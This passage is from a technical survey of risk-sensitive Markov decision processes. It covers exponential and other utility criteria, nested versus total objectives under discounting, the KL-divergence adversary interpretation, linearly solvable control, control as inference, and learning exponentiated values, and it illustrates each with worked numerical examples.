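for every possible g, while r and r̃ depend only on the first state and action. The difference δ·exp(−γg) − exp(−γr)·exp(−γδg) would therefore have to equal the constant r̃ for all g. As a function of g it has a single turning point, at g = r/(1 − δ), so it takes no value more than twice. Two different rewards are enough to produce infinitely many values of g.

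Skalse and Abate leave open whether their general theorem needs the lower limit of 0.5 on δ, but it does need some lower limit. For example, with δ = 0.1 and three actions in a single state, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 rank all sequences exactly as rewards of 0, 1 and 3 do, because the first step at which two sequences differ always outweighs everything after it. Yet neither return is a multiple of the other plus a constant.

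The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. If a designer only wants a particular stationary, deterministic policy to be optimal, Skalse and Abate show that some Markovian reward makes it so. They prefer to require that the reward rank every policy correctly, because learning algorithms seldom find the optimal policy in complicated environments, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. They add that most methods for learning a reward from human preferences or demonstrations assume a Markovian reward, and so use the wrong model when the people are averse to risk in the total reward.

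Tree-shaped processes are an exception. Only one path leads to each state, so the state determines the whole history, and a designer can choose rewards along the branches that add up to any function of the original return. Skalse and Abate object that this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting reward would give different behaviour in another environment. A much more practical version of the idea only requires the state to determine the sum of the rewards so far.

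### The total, with the reward so far in the state

Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, solve the problem for any continuous, strictly increasing utility function by adding the running total y to the state. Nothing counts as a reward along the way, and the agent collects u(y) at the end. With n steps to go,

V_n(s, y) = max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V_{n−1}(s′, y + r(s, a)),  V_0(s, y) = u(y)

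This is an ordinary Markov decision process on a larger state space, and its optimal policy depends on the state, the number of steps left and y. (Bäuerle and Rieder write it for costs and minimise.)

The extra variable, the reward collected so far, can change the agent's choice even when the state and date are the same. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility over total reward might have one choice left, between a sure 50 and a 60 per cent chance of 100. It takes the sure 50 if it has already collected 70 and gambles if it has collected 90, with the switch at about 78.

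Bäuerle and Rieder give the example of a gambler who stakes part of her capital on each of a series of independent games. If her utility is a power of her final capital, the best fraction to stake does not depend on her capital or the number of games left. With square-root utility and a 60 per cent chance of winning each game, that fraction is about 38 per cent, so her stake rises and falls with her capital. With exponential utility at γ = 0.02, she would stake about 10.1 every time, provided that she always has that much. In the exponential problem, the running total is only a common factor. Bäuerle and Rieder take it out of the recursion, which leaves Howard and Matheson's recursion.

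They also found that the effect of this kind of risk aversion can vanish in the long run. If the decision maker minimises the certainty equivalent of total cost under the utility y^κ with κ ≥ 1, then, under recurrence conditions, the lowest average cost per step is the same as in the risk-neutral case, whatever the value of κ. In the small-risk approximation, the risk premium is proportional to the variance of the total times the local risk aversion, (κ − 1)/y. Over n steps the variance grows in proportion to n while the local risk aversion falls in proportion to 1/n, so the total premium stays bounded and the premium per step goes to zero. An exponential utility has the same local risk aversion at every y, so its premium per step does not go to zero.

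Adding the running total y to the state makes the state space larger. Even when each reward takes only a few values, the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and a planner then has to round them. With discounting, the state must also include the weight δ^t that applies to the next reward. For power utilities, the ratio y/δ^t can replace both variables, because scaling all amounts by the same factor leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged.

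The same device works for some criteria that are not expected utilities. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz apply it to a class that includes conditional value at risk. The average of the worst fraction α of returns X equals the largest value, over all thresholds η, of

η − (1/α) · E[max(η − X, 0)]

For a fixed η, this is an expected utility of the return, which the planner can maximise by including the running total in the state. A one-dimensional search then finds the best η.

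### Objectives that need no running total

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which objectives a planner can optimise exactly without the extra variable in a finite, undiscounted process. Their planner works backwards from the end, stores for each state the entire distribution of the future return under the best action, and can compare actions by any score of that distribution, such as a mean, a quantile or a utility. They proved that, among scores that change continuously with the distribution, only the mean and the exponential certainty equivalents, or scores that give the same ranking as one of these, always lead to an optimal policy.

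The proof rests on two conditions. If one gamble scores higher than another, adding the same fixed sum to both must not reverse the order, because the planner has no record of the reward so far. Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not reverse it either, because the planner chooses in each state without regard to the other states the process might have reached. Given continuity, the condition on mixtures implies, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, that the score ranks gambles by expected utility. The condition on fixed sums then restricts the utility to linear and exponential functions. Howard and Matheson assumed the delta property as a preference, whereas here planning backwards requires almost the same property.

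Conditional value at risk passes the test for fixed sums but fails the one for mixtures. Suppose the agent maximizes the average of the worst half of outcomes. A fair coin either gives a reward of 100 and ends the process, or leads to a choice between a sure 10 and a second fair coin worth 0 or 30. At the second stage, the sure 10 is better because the worst half of the second coin's outcomes is 0. From the start, however, the worst half of all outcomes is whatever happens at the second stage, where the coin averages 15. The best plan is therefore to take the second coin, but a backward planner takes the 10.

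Storing whole distributions, as distributional reinforcement learning does, therefore doesn't let the planner optimise any more objectives exactly. It does help in evaluating a fixed policy. Marthe and colleagues show that when the algorithm represents each distribution by N equally likely values, the error is at most L·H·Δ/(2N) for a utility or a distorted mean whose slope is at most L, where H is the number of steps and Δ is the range of the returns. In a chain of 70 steps with N = 1000, the measured error in the distributions was about half of what their theory allows.

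Evaluation is also easier in another way. For a fixed policy, a planner can compute several statistics side by side, each helping to update the others. Marthe and colleagues, drawing on Rowland and colleagues (2019), report that in the undiscounted case this works exactly for families of functions x^k·exp(λx), with k running from 0 up to some limit. Moments belong here, and so does the sum of a linear and an exponential term,

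u(x) = x − b · exp(−γx), with b > 0 and γ > 0

This function describes an agent that becomes less cautious as its wealth grows, which the exponential alone cannot do. If the agent already holds y, the difference in expected utility between two gambles is a constant (the difference of their means) minus a multiple of exp(−γy). This difference can change sign only once as y rises, so the decision theorist David Bell called such functions *one-switch* utilities. With γ = 0.02 and b = 240, an agent facing one last choice takes the sure 50 if it has collected less than about 50, and the gamble if it has collected more.

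For a fixed policy, each of the two terms can be computed with one recursion. To find the best policy, the planner still has to track y, but in a finite problem only up to some level. Beyond that level, the exponential term is so small that it matters only for choosing among policies with the highest mean.

### Discounting makes caution fade

With a discount factor, even the exponential loses its simplicity. Suppose the agent has collected R by step t, in units of reward at the start, and will receive a further return G, in units of reward at step t. Its utility is proportional to

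exp(−γ(R + δ^t·G)) = exp(−γR) · exp(−(γδ^t)·G)

The reward so far still factors out. But the agent now weighs its future with the coefficient γδ^t in place of γ. Writing V(s; γ) for the best certainty equivalent from state s at coefficient γ, the recursion becomes

V(s; γ) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/γ) · log Σ p(s′ | s, a) · exp(−γδ·V(s′; γδ)) }

The value at γ depends on the values at γδ, those on the values at γδ², and so on without end.

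Suppose an agent with γ = 0.02 and δ = 0.9 chooses between the sure 50 and the 60 per cent chance of 100 at every step, forever. The two options are equally good when the coefficient is 0.0081, and γδ^t first falls below that value at step 9.

| Step | Coefficient γδ^t | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 36.6 | sure 50 |
| 4 | 0.0131 | 44.0 | sure 50 |
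| 8 | 0.0086 | 49.4 | sure 50 |
| 9 | 0.0077 | 50.4 | gamble |
| 20 | 0.0024 | 57.0 | gamble |

The agent takes the sure 50 through step 8 and gambles from step 9 on. The certainty equivalent of the whole stream is then about 519, compared with 500 for always taking the sure 50 and 473 for always gambling. The agent switches because discounting has made the stakes smaller, and an agent with exponential utility is nearly indifferent to risk when the stakes are small. The process and the agent's preferences stay the same throughout.

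Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, showed that optimal policies under exponential utility need not be stationary, even when the process is stationary. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz work through his example with δ = 0.5 and γ = 1. Every other period, a decision maker chooses between two independent gambles. Valued at the time of the choice, the first pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the second pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The second is better at risk-aversion coefficients above about 0.456. Discounting lowers the coefficient from 1 at the first choice to 0.25 at the next, so the best plan is to take the second gamble once and the first, which has the higher mean, ever after. That plan has a certainty equivalent of 1.64, compared with 1.53 for taking the second gamble every time.

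In a finite process some optimal policy always settles down in this way. Jaquette proved that it is *ultimately stationary*, that is, stationary from some step onwards. According to Thoppe and colleagues, that step depends on quantities that one typically doesn't know in advance. For infinite state spaces, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz warn, the result can fail. Thoppe and colleagues credit Chung and Sobel (1987) with showing that the agent needs to know only the state and the date, not the rest of the history. Chung and Sobel also studied equations for the entire distribution of the discounted return. (Marthe and colleagues, citing the same work, print the coefficient at step h with δ^(−h), which would make the agent more cautious over time. The recursion gives δ^h.)

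Computing a plan requires cutting off the infinite sequence of coefficients. According to Thoppe and colleagues, the method of Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023) uses the best risk-neutral policy after some step k and works backwards from there with the exact recursion. Thoppe and colleagues object that this ignores the risk aversion that remains at step k, but the loss from ignoring it can be bounded. If rewards lie within a range of width D, returns lie within a range of width W = D/(1 − δ), and by Hoeffding's lemma the certainty equivalent at coefficient γδ^k is at most γδ^k·W²/8 below the mean. Discounted back to the start, the loss is at most γδ^(2k)·W²/8. In the example with the sure 50, this bound guarantees that a cut at k = 50 gives a plan within 0.07 of the optimal 519, though any cut from step 9 on already gives the optimal plan. When δ is close to 1, W is large and δ^(2k) shrinks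 slowly, so k has to be much larger.

A harder question is whether anyone wants caution to fade over time. In the two-state process, a risky action earns 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a permanent loss of 10 per step. With γ = 0.1 applied to the total, the recursion prescribes the safe action through step 36 and the risky action from step 37 on. The process still enters the bad state with probability 1, as it does under the risk-neutral policy, but later. This is consistent from the standpoint of step 0, where a loss of 100 at step 37 is discounted to about 2, but someone who depends on the system at step 37 may still prefer the safe action.

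Much depends on what the discount factor stands for, a point that *Risk Sensitive MDPs* attributes to Whittle. In the risk-neutral problem, one can read δ either as a lower weight on later rewards or as the probability that the process survives to the next step. The two readings give the same expected total. Under an exponential they part. If the process ends with probability 1 − δ after each step and the rewards carry full weight until then, the expected value X(s) of exp(−γ·total) satisfies

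X(s) = min over a of exp(−γr(s, a)) · [(1 − δ) + δ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · X(s′)]

whenever it is finite, with the same γ at every step and, since nothing depends on the date, a stationary rule. An agent with γ = 0.02 then takes the sure 50 for as long as the process lasts. The certainty equivalent of the whole stream is only 145, although its mean is 500, because the length of the process is itself a gamble.

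### The value of what follows

The other way to get a stationary rule is to keep the discount weights and hold the coefficient fixed by decree. Thoppe and colleagues trace this to Porteus (1975), who required the decision maker to be consistent from stage to stage. The result is the *nested criterion*:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (δ/γ) · log Σ p(s′ | s, a) · exp(−γV(s′)) }

In words, a state is worth its reward plus δ times the certainty equivalent of the next state's worth. The agent takes a fresh certainty equivalent at every step, always with the coefficient γ. (Thoppe and colleagues parametrise by the coefficient on the return, which is γ/δ in this notation.)

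The certainty equivalent never falls when the outcomes rise, and it has the delta property. So if two guesses at V differ by at most c in every state, their certainty equivalents also differ by at most c. Multiplying by δ reduces this bound to δc, and taking the best action does not increase it. The operation is therefore a *contraction*. As with Bellman's equation, there is exactly one bounded solution, repeated substitution converges to it from any starting guess, and a stationary policy attains it. With δ = 0.9, an initial error of 1000 falls below 1 after 66 rounds. Jonnalagadda and colleagues prove the contraction for both signs of γ. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz prove existence and stationarity for their whole class of risk measures. That class includes conditional value at risk, which here needs no running total in the state.

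In the repeated choice the nested agent takes the sure 50 for ever, and in Jaquette's example it always picks the cautious gamble.

Without discounting, the nested and total criteria coincide for the exponential. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz say this holds for their whole class, but that can't be right, because in the two-coin example the sure 10 is optimal under the nested version of conditional value at risk and the coin is optimal under the total version.

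With discounting, the total and nested criteria differ for the exponential too. The main objection to the nested criterion is that the distribution of the return, which most people would use to judge how risky a policy is, does not determine its nested value. Suppose a reward two steps from now is 100 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the agent has nothing to decide. In one process the agent learns the outcome after the first step, and in another only after the second. The discounted return has the same distribution in both. At γ = 0.02 and δ = 0.9, the total criterion values both processes at 32.8, but the nested criterion values the first at 31.3 and the second at 29.6. Under the nested criterion, the agent would therefore give up some reward to learn earlier something it cannot act on.

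In defence of the nested criterion, one can say that it has no starting date, whereas the total criterion does and can therefore lead an agent to abandon its own plan. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz call a problem time-consistent if a decision maker who solves it again later, after some of the chance events, still finds the original plan optimal. Under the total criterion, the agent with the sure 50 plans at the start to gamble from step 9. If it solves the problem again at step 9, with γ = 0.02 and step 9 as the new beginning, it takes the sure 50 instead, and if it does this at every step it never gambles. It can avoid this by keeping the date, or the weight δ^t, as part of the state. A program can do this easily, but it is awkward for an institution, whose staff would have to accept that the acceptable level of risk rises every year because the project began long ago.

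Among the applications in Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's survey, the nested form is common in economics. Bommier and Le Grand (2019) used it and found that more risk-averse households always save more, which is not true under some other recursive preferences, including Epstein and Zin's. Operations researchers have used the total form for stocking decisions and airline bookings, where the horizon is usually short and the date is known anyway.

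### How far apart the two criteria are

For a risk-averse agent the nested value of a stationary policy is never higher than the certainty equivalent of its return. Thoppe and colleagues prove this with Jensen's inequality. Since z^δ is a concave function of z, for any future return G

E[exp(−γδG)] = E[(exp(−γG))^δ] ≤ (E[exp(−γG)])^δ

and taking −(1/γ)·log of both ends gives CE(δG) ≥ δ·CE(G). Shrinking a gamble reduces its risk premium more than in proportion. The total criterion includes this effect, and the nested one leaves it out at every step. The nested-optimal policy is therefore the stationary policy with the best guaranteed floor under its true certainty equivalent. In Jaquette's example that floor is 1.40, for a policy whose return is really worth 1.53.

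A policy that maximizes a lower bound on the total criterion can still be worse than another policy under that criterion. Thoppe and colleagues construct a process in which the agent returns to the same decision every other step. Action a gives no immediate reward and leads with probability 1/2 to a state with reward 4. Action b gives a reward of 0.5 and leads to that state with probability 1/4. Otherwise, both actions lead to a state with no reward. With a coefficient of 1 on the return, the nested criterion picks b for every discount factor. But for δ close enough to 1, always choosing a is better under the total criterion from every starting state, and its advantage grows without limit as δ approaches 1. At δ = 0.99, their formulas give certainty equivalents of about 60 for a and 52 for b. Action b is better while the coefficient is near 1, but under the total criterion the coefficient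 at time t is γδ^t, which is far below 1 for most of a long future.

For small γ, the total and nested criteria differ in how they discount variance. Let v_t be the average variance that the transition into step t adds to the value of the state there. The total criterion subtracts (γ/2)·Σ δ^(2t)·v_t from the mean, because the discount weight is squared in a variance, while the nested criterion subtracts (γ/2)·Σ δ^t·v_t. If v_t is the same at every step, the nested penalty is larger by a factor of (1 + δ)/δ, which is 2.1 at δ = 0.9 and close to 2 for δ near 1. Using the nested equation to approximate the total therefore requires roughly halving the coefficient. This is consistent with Jonnalagadda and colleagues' result that, for a fixed policy and discount factor, the gap is of order γ as γ goes to zero.

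Thoppe and colleagues also give a bound that does not require a small γ. If rewards are non-negative and every stationary policy eventually reaches a set of terminal states, the best values of E[exp(−γ·return)] that stationary policies reach under the two criteria differ by at most K(1 − δ), where K bounds the expected number of further steps before termination. The bound shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1, which is consistent with there being no gap in an undiscounted process that terminates. But the bound is in units of the exponential, which lies between 0 and 1 here, and not in units of reward. With K = 10 and δ = 0.99, it allows a difference of 0.1. If the best return is 50 and γ is 0.1, the exponential is only 0.0067, so the bound does not usefully limit how much reward the nested policy gives up.

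## The transformation as a change of probabilities

In the persistent two-state chain, runs that almost never occur largely determined the certainty equivalent, because the exponential weights them as if they were common. More precisely, the exponential objective is an ordinary mean under altered probabilities, plus a penalty for altering them.

### The variational identity

The charge depends on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or relative entropy, which measures how far a distribution Q departs from a distribution P:

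KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log(Q(x)/P(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. This follows from Jensen's inequality: the logarithm is concave, so Σ Q·log(P/Q) ≤ log Σ P ≤ 0. The divergence is infinite if Q gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under P.

For γ > 0 and bounded X, the identity that bears the names of Donsker and Varadhan is

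−(1/γ) · log E_P[exp(−γX)] = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/γ) · KL(Q‖P) }

The left side is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility. The distribution that attains the minimum is the *tilted distribution*,

Q\*(x) = P(x) · exp(−γx) / Z, with Z = E_P[exp(−γX)]

To prove the identity, take the logarithm of Q/Q\*, which is log(Q/P) + γx + log Z, and average it under Q:

KL(Q‖Q\*) = KL(Q‖P) + γ·E_Q[X] + log Z

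Dividing by γ and rearranging gives

E_Q[X] + (1/γ)·KL(Q‖P) = −(1/γ)·log Z + (1/γ)·KL(Q‖Q\*)

The last term is zero at Q = Q\* and positive everywhere else, which completes the proof. This term is also the exact error from using the wrong Q.

The gamble from the background section pays 100 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. At γ = 0.02 it is worth 36.6. Each row below shows one choice of Q.

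| Chance of winning under Q | Mean under Q | Charge, 50·KL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (unchanged) | 60.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.3 | 30.0 | 9.2 | 39.2 |
| 0.169 (tilted) | 16.9 | 19.7 | 36.6 |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 45.8 | 45.8 |

For small γ, tilting lowers the mean by about γ·Var(X), and the relative-entropy term adds back about half of that. The net reduction is about (γ/2)·Var(X), as in the mean-variance formula. In this example, tilting lowers the mean by 43.1 and the relative-entropy term adds back 19.7, leaving a risk premium of 23.4.

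### An opponent who pays to change the odds

The right side of the identity describes a game. After the decision maker has chosen a gamble, an opponent may change its probabilities to lower the mean, but must give the decision maker 1/γ units of reward, the risk tolerance, per unit of KL divergence. The opponent cannot change a sure 50, because every other outcome has probability zero. At the flip point, γ = 0.0081, the opponent cuts the chance of winning the gamble to 0.4, which lowers its mean to 40, and gives the decision maker 10, so the gamble is also worth 50.

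The game also explains the infinite expected utilities in the previous sections. In Liu and Koenig's example, each attempt to reach the goal has a reward of −1 and fails with probability 0.5. If the opponent makes failure certain, the KL divergence is log 2 per attempt, so the opponent's penalty is log(2)/γ per attempt. When γ is greater than log 2, this penalty is smaller than the reward of 1 that the agent loses on each attempt, so the opponent gains from every attempt and can keep the process going forever.

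Other penalties for changing the probabilities give other attitudes to risk. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz state the corresponding formula for their class of risk measures, with different divergences in place of KL. For conditional value at risk, the opponent can multiply any probability by up to 1/α without penalty, but by no more than that. With α = 0.5, the gamble's chance of losing doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 and its mean falls to 20, the average over the worst half of its distribution.

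Control engineers found the game before they had this general derivation. Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, studied linear systems with Gaussian noise and the exponential of a quadratic cost. He showed that the best controllers match those of a cooperative and a noncooperative game without noise. A single step is enough to see why. Suppose a controller steers a system to a distance m from its target, noise w with variance σ² is added, and the reward is −(m + w)²/2. The exponential objective is

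−m² / (2(1 − γσ²)) + (1/(2γ)) · log(1 − γσ²)

Suppose an opponent chooses w directly and incurs a penalty of w²/(2γσ²). The opponent's best choice is w = mγσ²/(1 − γσ²), and the value of the game is the first term above. The second term does not depend on m, so the controller's problem is the same with the opponent as with random noise. A risk-neutral controller could ignore the noise, which would only subtract σ²/2 from the reward. In the risk-sensitive case, σ² changes how much a given distance matters, and Jacobson's controllers depend on the noise covariance. When γσ² reaches 1, the objective is minus infinity for every m. Whittle extended the theory in 1981 to controllers that see the state only through noisy measurements.

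Economists use the game to model doubt about the probabilities. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004), a decision maker fears that the true process is a perturbation of an approximate model, and relative entropy limits the size of the perturbation. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) identifies the entropy-penalised problem as the basis of the known link between risk-sensitive and robust control. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* calls the opponent a malevolent "second agent" and proposes using asset prices to determine the strength of a preference for robustness.

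Someone who dislikes risk and trusts the odds makes the same choices as someone who is indifferent to risk and believes the tilted odds. The two could still justify γ differently, because data can be used to test beliefs about the odds but not attitudes to risk. If Q is the true distribution, KL(Q‖P) is the average amount by which one observation raises the log-likelihood of Q relative to P. For the tilted gamble it is 0.39, so about a dozen plays would be needed to reach odds of a hundred to one in favour of Q. In Thoppe and colleagues' two-state process, γ = 0.1 turns a 1 per cent chance of permanent loss into 99.6 per cent. A single step without the loss is then about 220 times more likely under the original odds than under the tilted ones. Someone who has taken the risky action a few times without the loss therefore can't justify that much caution by doubting the model, only by strongly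 disliking the loss.

### One transition at a time

In a Markov decision process, the opponent can change the odds one transition at a time. Applying the identity to the certainty equivalent inside the undiscounted recursion gives

V_n(s) = max over a, min over q of { r(s, a) + Σ q(s′)·V_{n−1}(s′) + (1/γ)·KL(q‖p(·|s, a)) }

where n is the number of steps left and q is the opponent's choice of transition probabilities. The best choice is q\*(s′) ∝ p(s′|s, a)·exp(−γV_{n−1}(s′)), which shifts probability towards states with poor prospects. *Risk Sensitive MDPs* derives the long-run version and identifies it as an Isaacs equation, the counterpart of Bellman's equation for a game between two players.

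For a fixed deterministic policy, multiplying the one-step tilts along a run gives the tilt of the whole run. The normalising factor at each step is exp(−γ(V_n(s) − r)), so the intermediate values cancel. The tilted probability of the run is therefore its original probability times exp(−γ·return), divided by exp(−γ·V) for the starting state.

Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proves that minimising an expected exponential cost over a finite horizon is equivalent to planning against this opponent. This matters in practice because worst-case planning is often too conservative, or intractable when the transition probabilities are uncertain, whereas the exponential recursion is easy to compute. (Two misprints could trip up a reader. Osogami weights the divergence by γ instead of 1/γ, which would make the opponent weaker as risk aversion grows. *Risk Sensitive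 MDPs* has the opponent minimise cost, where for a risk-averse controller it should maximise cost minus the charge.)

Osogami also treats conditional value at risk applied anew at every step, where the opponent may multiply each transition probability by up to 1/α. Under the total criterion, the 1/α limit applies to the probability of the whole run, which is why the two criteria disagreed in the two-coin example. KL penalties add up along a run, so for the exponential criterion without discounting it makes no difference whether the opponent is penalized at each step or once for the whole run.

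With discounting, the total and nested criteria differ again. Under the total criterion, the opponent incurs the full penalty for changing the probabilities at step t, while the rewards it can take away shrink like δ^t. It therefore changes the probabilities less and less, and the agent becomes less cautious over time. The nested criterion discounts the penalties along with the rewards, so the agent stays equally cautious. Because the discounted penalties are smaller, the nested value of a policy can't exceed its total value, which Thoppe and colleagues proved by a different method.

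The gain g is the smallest long-run sum of mean reward per step and average charge per step that the opponent can achieve by altering the chain. *The operator approach to entropy games* (2019) traces this result to Donsker and Varadhan's 1975 formula for the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with non-negative entries, and credits Anantharam and Borkar with extending it to risk-sensitive control, including infinite state spaces.

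In the persistent chain at γ = 1, the opponent lowers the chance of leaving the unpaid state from 0.1 to about 0.002 per step and raises the chance of returning to it from 0.1 to 0.865. The mean reward per step falls from 1 to 0.004, and adding the charge of 0.099 gives the gain of 0.103. The opponent could also keep the process in the unpaid state forever at a charge of −log 0.9 = 0.105 per step, which is why the gain cannot exceed 0.105.

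Any altered chain gives an upper bound on g. A lower bound comes from the Collatz–Wielandt formula, which *The operator approach to entropy games* describes as the dual of Donsker and Varadhan's. If Q is now the matrix of multipliers and x is any vector with positive entries, the largest ratio (Qx)_i/x_i is at least the eigenvalue λ. A planner can therefore bound the gain on both sides without solving for it exactly.

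### When the agent sets the odds

For a negative γ, the same algebra gives a maximum:

(1/|γ|) · log E_P[exp(|γ|X)] = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − (1/|γ|) · KL(Q‖P) }

In *KL-regularised control*, the agent chooses Q. P describes how a system behaves under a reference policy, and the agent is penalised for departing from that policy. The same penalty is common in language-model training. If the agent can choose any distribution over runs, the best value it can reach is the risk-seeking certainty equivalent of the return under the reference policy. At γ = −0.02, the agent would raise the gamble's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.917. The mean of 91.7 less a penalty of 12.9 gives the 78.8 in the background section's table. The agent need not like risk to benefit from variation in the reference outcomes, because it can shift probability towards the good ones.

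*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) lets a controller choose the transition probabilities directly. Each step costs c(s), which depends on the state, plus the KL divergence of the chosen probabilities from the *passive dynamics*, the transition probabilities without control. In an example from *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009), a fair coin costs 1 if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when the controller biases the coin to land heads with probability 0.27. Leaving the coin fair costs 0.5, and forcing tails costs log 2, or 0.69.

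With v(s) the lowest expected total cost from state s and z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which Todorov calls the *desirability* of the state, Bellman's equation becomes

z(s) = exp(−c(s)) · Σ p(s′|s) · z(s′)

The tilt solves the minimization over actions in closed form, which leaves a linear equation. It is Howard and Matheson's recursion for a process without choices, with reward −c and γ = −1. Solving it takes about as much work as half a step of policy iteration. With discounting, z(s′) becomes z(s′)^δ and the equation is no longer linear.

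Todorov also used the method to approximate other problems. On a graph of 190,914 internet routers, it computed shortest paths about five times faster than dynamic programming, and the lengths were exact after rounding down. For a machine-repair problem with ordinary actions, the resulting policy was 0.9 per cent worse than the optimum, while a random policy was 64 per cent worse. He had not yet compared the method thoroughly with dedicated shortest-path algorithms. The method's main restriction is that it assumes the controller can change the transition probabilities at will, as long as it doesn't make impossible transitions possible. This assumption fails for a driver on an icy road, who can slow down but can't make a skid less likely at the same speed.

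*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) combines both uses of KL. A controller proposes transition probabilities, and an adversary changes them with a penalty of 1/α per unit of divergence, where α > 0 means risk aversion. If α is negative, the second player cooperates with the controller. The controller's own penalty is a Rényi divergence, a generalisation of KL, which keeps the equation linear. The best value is then the certainty equivalent of the passive dynamics at a risk-aversion coefficient of α − 1, where α comes from risk aversion and −1 from the ability to control. At α = 1 these cancel, and the best value is the expected cost of the uncontrolled system. Above 1, the adversary dominates, and the system drifts towards high-cost states.

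*InFlow* (2026), a paper on planning seasonal energy storage, applies the identity twice in one solver, once to the controls and once to the transitions.

### Inference over whole trajectories

Control as inference treats planning as a problem in probability. In Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), every reward is negative, and each step has a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(reward). The problem is to infer how the system probably behaved, given that every variable was "yes". By Bayes' rule, the conditional probability of a run is proportional to its original probability times exp(return). This is the tilted distribution with γ = −1. Dividing the rewards by a temperature gives other negative values of γ. *Decision, Inference, and Information* writes the tilt with discounted costs and, like Todorov, calls the normaliser the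 desirability function.

If transitions are deterministic, only the actions are random, so conditioning changes only the policy. Levine shows that the result maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random it is. If transitions are random, conditioning changes them too, and the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ p(s′|s, a) · exp(V(s′))

which is a risk-seeking certainty equivalent. Levine explains that the agent in effect assumes it can influence the dynamics at a price, so it assumes away the unlikely but terrible outcomes of risky actions.

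Suppose an agent with a temperature of 50 (γ = −0.02) chooses between a sure 50 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.3. The gamble's mean is 30, but inference assigns it a value of 53.5 and raises the probability of winning to 0.76. With equal prior probabilities for the two actions, the agent gambles 52 per cent of the time.

Levine's remedy is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and let only the policy vary. The backup becomes

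Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) · V(s′), V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

with an ordinary expectation over chance and a soft maximum over actions. The agent now values the gamble at 30 and takes it 40 per cent of the time. The maximum in the identity now runs over fewer distributions, so the result is a lower bound on the value that exact inference gives. Levine calls this somewhat unsatisfying as a departure from the standard framework. It is still the right objective for an agent that controls only its own actions, whereas Todorov's controller, which can change the transitions, should use the tilt over whole runs.

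### The same objective, estimated differently

Averaging exp(−γ·return) under P gives the same number as taking the mean under the tilted distribution and adding the charge, provided the planner can sum over every run. With a limited number of simulated runs, the two calculations can give very different answers. In the persistent chain, a sample of 1,000 runs of 100 steps under P has only about a 3 per cent chance of including a run that never leaves the unpaid state, but such runs make up 81 per cent of the tilted distribution.

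Estimates from P are also too high on average when γ is positive, because −log is convex. For the gamble, the exact value is 36.6, but the average estimate is 60 from one sample and 38.7 from ten. Maddison, Lawson and colleagues prove the same bias in *Particle Value Functions* (2017) for a method that simulates several runs together and repeatedly copies those with large exponential weights. The estimate is too high on average for a risk-averse agent and too low for a risk-seeking one, and it approaches the exact value as the number of runs grows.

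Sampling from the tilted distribution Q\* would remove the error. With the importance weight P/Q\*, the product exp(−γ·return)·P/Q\* equals Z for every run, so a single run gives the exact answer. But the formula for Q\* contains Z, so when Z is unknown, an algorithm has to learn an approximation to Q\* from samples.

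## Learning values under an exponential objective

Every recursion so far assumes that the planner knows the transition probabilities. A learner has only a record of moves, each giving the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. For risk-neutral problems, Q-learning uses these records to estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. After each move, it shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards r + δ·max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. This target is noisy, but its expected value is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, so the noise averages out over many moves.

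### A logarithm outside the average

Under the nested criterion, the equation for Q is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (δ/γ) · log Σ p(s′ | s, a) · exp(−γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Because the average is inside a logarithm, a single sampled transition no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side, as Thoppe and colleagues point out. If one sampled s′ replaces the sum, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving r + δ·max Q(s′, a′). A learner that uses this target learns the risk-neutral values, whatever γ is.

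The way out is to learn the exponentiated value. Without discounting, X(s, a) = exp(−γQ(s, a)) satisfies

X(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · exp(−γr) · min X(s′, a′)

for a risk-averse agent, with a maximum in place of the minimum for a risk-seeking one. The average is outermost again. After each move the learner can shift X(s, a) towards exp(−γr)·min X(s′, a′), and it can recover Q as −(1/γ)·log X whenever it needs to.

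With discounting, the exponent needs some care. Exponentiating with the coefficient γ gives an equation in which the whole average is raised to the power δ, which biases a one-sample estimate just as the logarithm did. Thoppe and colleagues use the coefficient γ/δ instead. Then x(s, a) = exp(−(γ/δ)·Q(s, a)) satisfies

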